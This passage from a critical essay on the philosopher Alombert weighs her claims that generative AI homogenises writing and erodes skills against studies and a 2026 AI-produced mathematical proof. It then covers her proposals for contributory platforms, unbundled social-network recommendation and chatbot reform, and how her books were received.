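Alombert wrote in 2025 that the calculations behind generative AI "renforcent les moyennes" (reinforce averages) and amplify biases. A year later she explained why to Verdier and Lemoine. One can predict that 99 people in 100 will get up for work, but not that a particular man will have a nightmare, decide he can't stand his boss any longer and stay at home. Algorithms "always" predict what is most probable, she argued, and people who accept the predictions become more predictable themselves.

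Experiments on writing partly confirm this. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with the model's help more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories also resembled each other more than those written without help.

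But predicting probable text may not be enough to make writing more uniform. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3, although both models predict probable text. The similarity came mainly from passages InstructGPT supplied, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before. This suggests that companies could reduce the effect by changing how they train their models. The study also found no sign that a writer's own style changes within a session, though it may over several years.

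Alombert expects the uniformity to grow as generated text fills the internet and companies train new models on it. She cites a 2024 article in *Nature* in which researchers trained successive models on the output of earlier ones. The quality fell, and rare material disappeared first. The experiment mostly replaced human writing with generated writing, whereas companies can keep the human writing and select what they add to it. Their models have continued to improve.

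The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test, and Alombert more or less proposed it herself. In the conversation published that June, she listed a new mathematical theorem among the singular breaks through which a culture develops, and which she said prediction threatens to eliminate. On 2 December 2026, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. (Such an operator is roughly an infinite version of a matrix, and the question is whether there is always a smaller part of the space that it never moves anything out of.) Claude's paper proves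 that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A system that predicts probable signs can do more than repeat what is common. The model calculates each step from everything that precedes it, so after several pages of unfamiliar reasoning, the most probable next line may be one that nobody has written before. Developers also reward models for correct answers, however unusual. This method suits mathematics because a computer can check a proof. A computer can't check a student's essay in the same way, and a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings has some reason to prefer what most people like. Alombert's claim holds up fairly well for everyday writing with popular chatbots, but not as a general law about what AI can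 produce.

### What a machine's proof shows about its users

The counterexample doesn't show that people who work with AI keep their own skills, because a machine can produce excellent work even when people no longer know how to do that work themselves.

The theoretical model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) distinguishes what a person can reason out and check unaided (*k*) from the work that person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone (*b*). If a student hands in Claude's five pages without being able to follow them, the mathematics is still correct, but only *b* has grown. A mathematician who works through the proof until she can reconstruct it removes that debt. The researchers at Anthropic who confirmed the argument needed their own mathematical knowledge to do so, and their success does not show whether the next generation will acquire it.

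These definitions don't measure either quantity in real mathematicians. Better systems could make the loss more likely, since people have more reason to delegate to a machine that is usually right. But better systems could also give people more good proofs to learn from. To find out, researchers would have to test mathematicians after taking the machine away, as Bastani's team did with the Turkish students.

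## What Alombert proposes and how the book was received

When people lose skills by delegating work to machines, Alombert would rather change the machines than have people use them less. She titled a December 2024 article "Numérique et IA : non pas y renoncer, mais les transformer" (digital technology and AI: not giving them up but transforming them). In the summer of 2023, when *Schizophrénie numérique* was new, she had already told En Question that citizens should help design digital technologies as well as use them. Her detailed proposals for social networks and chatbots came after the French book, from 2024 onwards.

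### Designing tools for a place or a school subject

Alombert calls her method contributory research. Academics, engineers, residents, professionals, elected representatives and businesses work out together which digital tools would suit life in a particular place, then build them together. Otherwise, she thinks, companies will impose the same devices everywhere and use marketing to get people to accept them. She borrows the writer Evgeny Morozov's term "technological solutionism" for the belief that one technical fix can solve social and political problems whatever their local history.

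Her main example was education. She told En Question that schools should ask how digital technology changes the practice of each subject before rushing to bring in new tools. In her view, the devices that might help in philosophy, mathematics and geography are completely different. The teachers of each subject would therefore work with students, researchers and engineers to decide what they could design that respects the discipline's own rules for establishing knowledge. Geographers might want layered maps that a class can annotate and correct, for instance, while philosophers might want to set rival readings of a passage side by side. Alombert advises schools against merely replacing paper with screens, because the change would damage the relationships through which people pass on knowledge.

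Alombert worked with researchers in information and communication science and a software developer on one tool of the kind she recommends, a program that transcribes the speech in online videos and lets people search it by keyword. A student who searches for "pharmakon" finds the moment when a lecturer uses the word, but still has to listen and decide what the lecturer means by it. A chatbot would give the student a finished answer, perhaps without its sources. Alombert insists that the difference lies in the tools' design, not only in how carefully people use them.

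The experiment with mathematics students in Turkey supports her on this point, since the chatbot that harmed learning and the one that did not ran on the same OpenAI model. There is less evidence for contributory research, and Alombert cited no results from Stiegler's programme in Plaine Commune when she recommended the method in 2023. Cost is also a difficulty. A company can spread the cost of one chatbot over hundreds of millions of users, while a tool for the geography teachers of one district serves a few hundred people and still needs maintenance after the researchers have left.

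In their 2024 book *Le capital que je ne suis pas !*, Alombert and the economist Gaël Giraud suggested paying for such work through a common fund under democratic control, with contributions from the large generative AI companies. The fund would finance good content and contributory platforms. Alombert argues that these companies have taken material from authors and volunteers, and that a fund would be simpler than paying each author individually.

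### Wikipedia as a partial model

Alombert's larger examples are platforms whose users produce and judge the content. Radio, cinema and television sent material from a few producers to a large audience, whereas digital media also allow the audience to answer and publish. Wikipedia is the example she uses most often.

In her 2025 essay on collective AI, Alombert compares Wikipedia with ChatGPT. Volunteers write a Wikipedia article, argue about it under shared rules and can correct it later, so readers have some reason to trust the result. ChatGPT's users type a request and receive an output, but cannot see or change what happens in between. She calls platforms like Wikipedia "contributory", because users help to make them, and "hermeneutic", because they leave room for interpretation and debate. Both ideas come from Stiegler, who wanted algorithms to help people interpret and deliberate, and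 not only to extract statistics from their data.

Wikipedia works at scale. Volunteers have kept it going since 2001 in hundreds of languages, and it is one of the most visited websites in the world. Alombert concedes that it has many problems, and it is only a partial model for other reasons too. Most readers never edit it, and a student can copy from it as thoughtlessly as from a chatbot. People also visit an encyclopedia to look something up, whereas they often open a social network with nothing particular in mind. Wikipedia's success is therefore weak evidence that a social network run on similar principles would keep an audience.

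In the 2026 conversation, Alombert added some smaller platforms. Pol.is lets large groups respond to political proposals and identifies those that opposing camps can both accept. Entourage and BipPop connect volunteers with isolated people who need help. She considers such services more innovative than ChatGPT because they make new collective practices possible, while people could already write novels and recipes without a chatbot. The comparison understates what generative AI can do, since nobody had settled the invariant subspace problem before an AI model did. But it shows that by progress she means a change in what people can do together.

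### Opening up recommendations

Tournesol is the closest of her examples to a replacement for the commercial feed. The mathematician Lê Nguyen Hoang heads the association that runs it. Users judge videos by criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject, and an algorithm recommends videos based on those judgements instead of view counts. Alombert does not say how many people use it. Tournesol also has to attract viewers to its own service, which the big networks have already done.

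Her work at the Conseil national du numérique dealt with that obstacle. The council published *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* in February 2024, after Alombert, her fellow member Joëlle Toledano and the council's secretary general, Jean Cattan, had a hearing at the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on news and public debate. According to the council's English summary, *Fostering the wealth of networks* (2024), Toledano and Alombert wanted an independent review of how much technology companies contribute to value creation. The review would help set the conditions for opening social networks to outside developers and for a fair relationship with generative AI.

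A month later, in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, Alombert (2024) proposed moving from private automatic recommendation to recommendation by citizens, and "unbundling" social networks. *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (2024), the Conseil national du numérique's press release for her note, contrasted this approach with proposed measures that restrict what citizens can do and leave the services unchanged, such as banning smartphones in some public places or rationing people's daily data.

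At present, one company stores people's posts, connects them with their friends and decides what each of them sees. Unbundling would let someone else decide what they see. A user could stay on TikTok but have Tournesol, a newspaper or a library select the videos. French readers know the word for unbundling, *dégroupage*, from telecommunications, where the former state monopoly had to let competitors use its lines.

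The council's version of the idea, "algorithmic pluralism", would require commercial networks to accept alternative recommendation systems. Alombert told Verdier and Lemoine that the final report of the États généraux and the report of a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok had both taken it up. She also signed a public call to open the networks, published on the website of AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates algorithms. The other signatories included the free-expression group Article 19 and Gilles Babinet, co-president of the council. These reports and appeals are not legally binding on platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but the platforms still design that feed.

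None of Alombert's examples shows that recommendation by citizens can work at the scale of a commercial network. The technical side looks feasible, because since 2023 the social network Bluesky has let users choose among feeds that outsiders build. It is less clear that choosing feeds would improve anyone's attention. Many users would probably keep the default feed, and some would choose one that held them even longer. Someone may sincerely vote for a lecture on climate policy and still prefer football clips after work. Infinite scrolling and notifications would also remain unless regulators dealt with them separately.

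Alombert would extend some of these reforms to chatbots. She wants companies to show sources by default, to let users decide how a chatbot addresses them, and to stop chatbots from saying "I", which she thinks encourages people to confide in a commercial product. These changes would be easier to make than a new kind of social network, and researchers could test each in an ordinary experiment.

### Broadcasts and interviews in 2023

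French-language radio stations took an interest in Alombert's ideas as soon as the book came out. The publication list at Université Paris 8 includes an April 2023 programme on France Culture, the public cultural station, billed as rethinking the mind "from ChatGPT to TikTok". In May, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF aired a programme called "Schizophrénie numérique et courts-circuits". The same month RFI, France's international radio station, invited her to discuss human and artificial intelligence with Daniel Andler, a philosopher of cognitive science. She returned to France Culture in July for a debate on how to get beyond the "war of intelligences", and in November for a programme on choice in the digital age.

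In the En Question interview that summer, Ghins asked whether Silicon Valley's engineers and entrepreneurs might already have the digital culture that everyone else lacks. Alombert answered that they have ideologies, meaning discourses that serve industrial projects. She gave the example of the investor Peter Thiel, whose extreme libertarianism, she said, would destroy public power and leave individuals to adapt to technological systems. She argued that a culture needs room for discussion and interpretation, and that these entrepreneurs want to replace both with calculation.

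No signed review of the 2023 book from a French newspaper or journal is readily available online, though some may exist in print or behind paywalls. The interviews are no substitute, because an interviewer usually helps an author explain a book and doesn't have to judge it. The broadcasts show that producers thought Alombert worth hearing when ChatGPT was new, but not whether French critics admired, disliked or ignored the book.

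### Han's review of the English collection

Han, a doctoral student in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reviewed the English collection favourably in April 2025. He accepts her shift from asking what AI is to asking what it does, and raises no objection to her arguments.

Han adds a comparison with Walter Lippmann, whom Alombert does not mention. Lippmann, an American journalist, opened *Public Opinion* (1922) with a chapter on the world outside and the pictures in people's heads. Han reads him as wanting journalism to correct citizens who had gone astray, and connects this with the later wish to steer people through their digital surroundings. The comparison places Alombert's criticism of nudging in a longer history, in which well-meaning reformers as well as companies have distrusted the public's judgement.

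Han also states his politics more bluntly than Alombert usually does. He writes that AI can serve emancipation only if the profit motive and "transhumanist libertarianism" both disappear. Yet he quotes Simondon's warning that collective ownership of machines will not reduce alienation unless people also come to understand the machines. Less convincingly, he describes AI as an enormous speculative asset whose applications are largely unclear. That was debatable in 2025 and is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026.

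The review is more useful as a guide to the book than as an evaluation of it. Han gives Alombert's political project a single sentence and doesn't ask whether contributory platforms work. He also doesn't examine the evidence that digital services harm attention or memory.

### Lemoine's question about *De la bêtise artificielle*

Alombert faced closer questioning over her later book, *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity", 2025), in a conversation she and colleagues published in June 2026. Lemoine admired much of the book, particularly its argument that the real danger is the loss of singular ways of speaking, not a technological singularity. But he found its opening far more balanced than its title, and asked why she would treat AI as a poison from the start if a pharmakon is both a remedy and a poison.

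Part of her answer was that she had stressed the poison to counter companies, which already promote AI as the remedy for everything, with chatbots for the lonely, automated tutors for schools that lack teachers and companion robots for understaffed care homes. She admitted that the title was a little provocative. Stressing the harm is reasonable in a polemical book, but it means the book's emphasis isn't an estimate of how much harm and good AI does.

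Her other answer was that the technology is ambivalent, but that the industrial and economic model behind today's generative AI is "intrinsically toxic". This fits badly with her own theory. She follows Plato in holding that writing could weaken memory, though no such model lay behind the alphabet. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay misses the same practice whether the chatbot belongs to OpenAI or to the ministry of education. The business model therefore can't be what makes delegation harmful, and Simondon's warning about ownership supports the same conclusion.

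The business model helps explain why companies choose harmful designs. Alombert describes an "attachment economy", in which chatbots keep customers by agreeing with them, much as feeds keep them by capturing their attention. A company that earns money when people return has more reason to supply answers than to make students struggle for them. But commercial pressure doesn't rule out other designs. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions, although they can switch it off.

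Later in the conversation, Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in a different form. Alombert hoped for other algorithmic technologies, including small specialised models that run locally, rather than a better version of today's conversational AI. Lemoine and Verdier thought the economics might favour small models anyway. Lemoine noted that a model with three to seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) can run on a personal computer, and Verdier argued that farmers, lawyers and teachers don't need a system that knows everything about everyone. Alombert's answer makes the word "pharmakon" less apt, because she finds most of the remedy in Wikipedia or Tournesol and most of the poison in ChatGPT, whereas Plato's Theuth and Thamus were arguing about a single invention, writing.

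She was less critical of particular uses. When Verdier described students who load a course into an AI model for help with revising, she agreed that teachers should encourage them. She also accepted that AI might help people who have difficulty expressing themselves in a particular language or style, but warned that they could become dependent on it and that not everyone can afford the best subscription. Many of these people rely on the same commercial services she calls toxic. If people learn from these services, the services can be both remedy and poison under the present business model, as Lemoine had suggested.

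Her advice to schools also depends less on business models than her reply to Lemoine does, and schools could try it now with existing chatbots. She thinks pupils should learn to write with a pencil and construct an argument before they write prompts, just as they learn to multiply on paper before they use a calculator. Teachers could then give more credit for original interpretations and group work, which she believes pupils would be less tempted to hand over to a machine.
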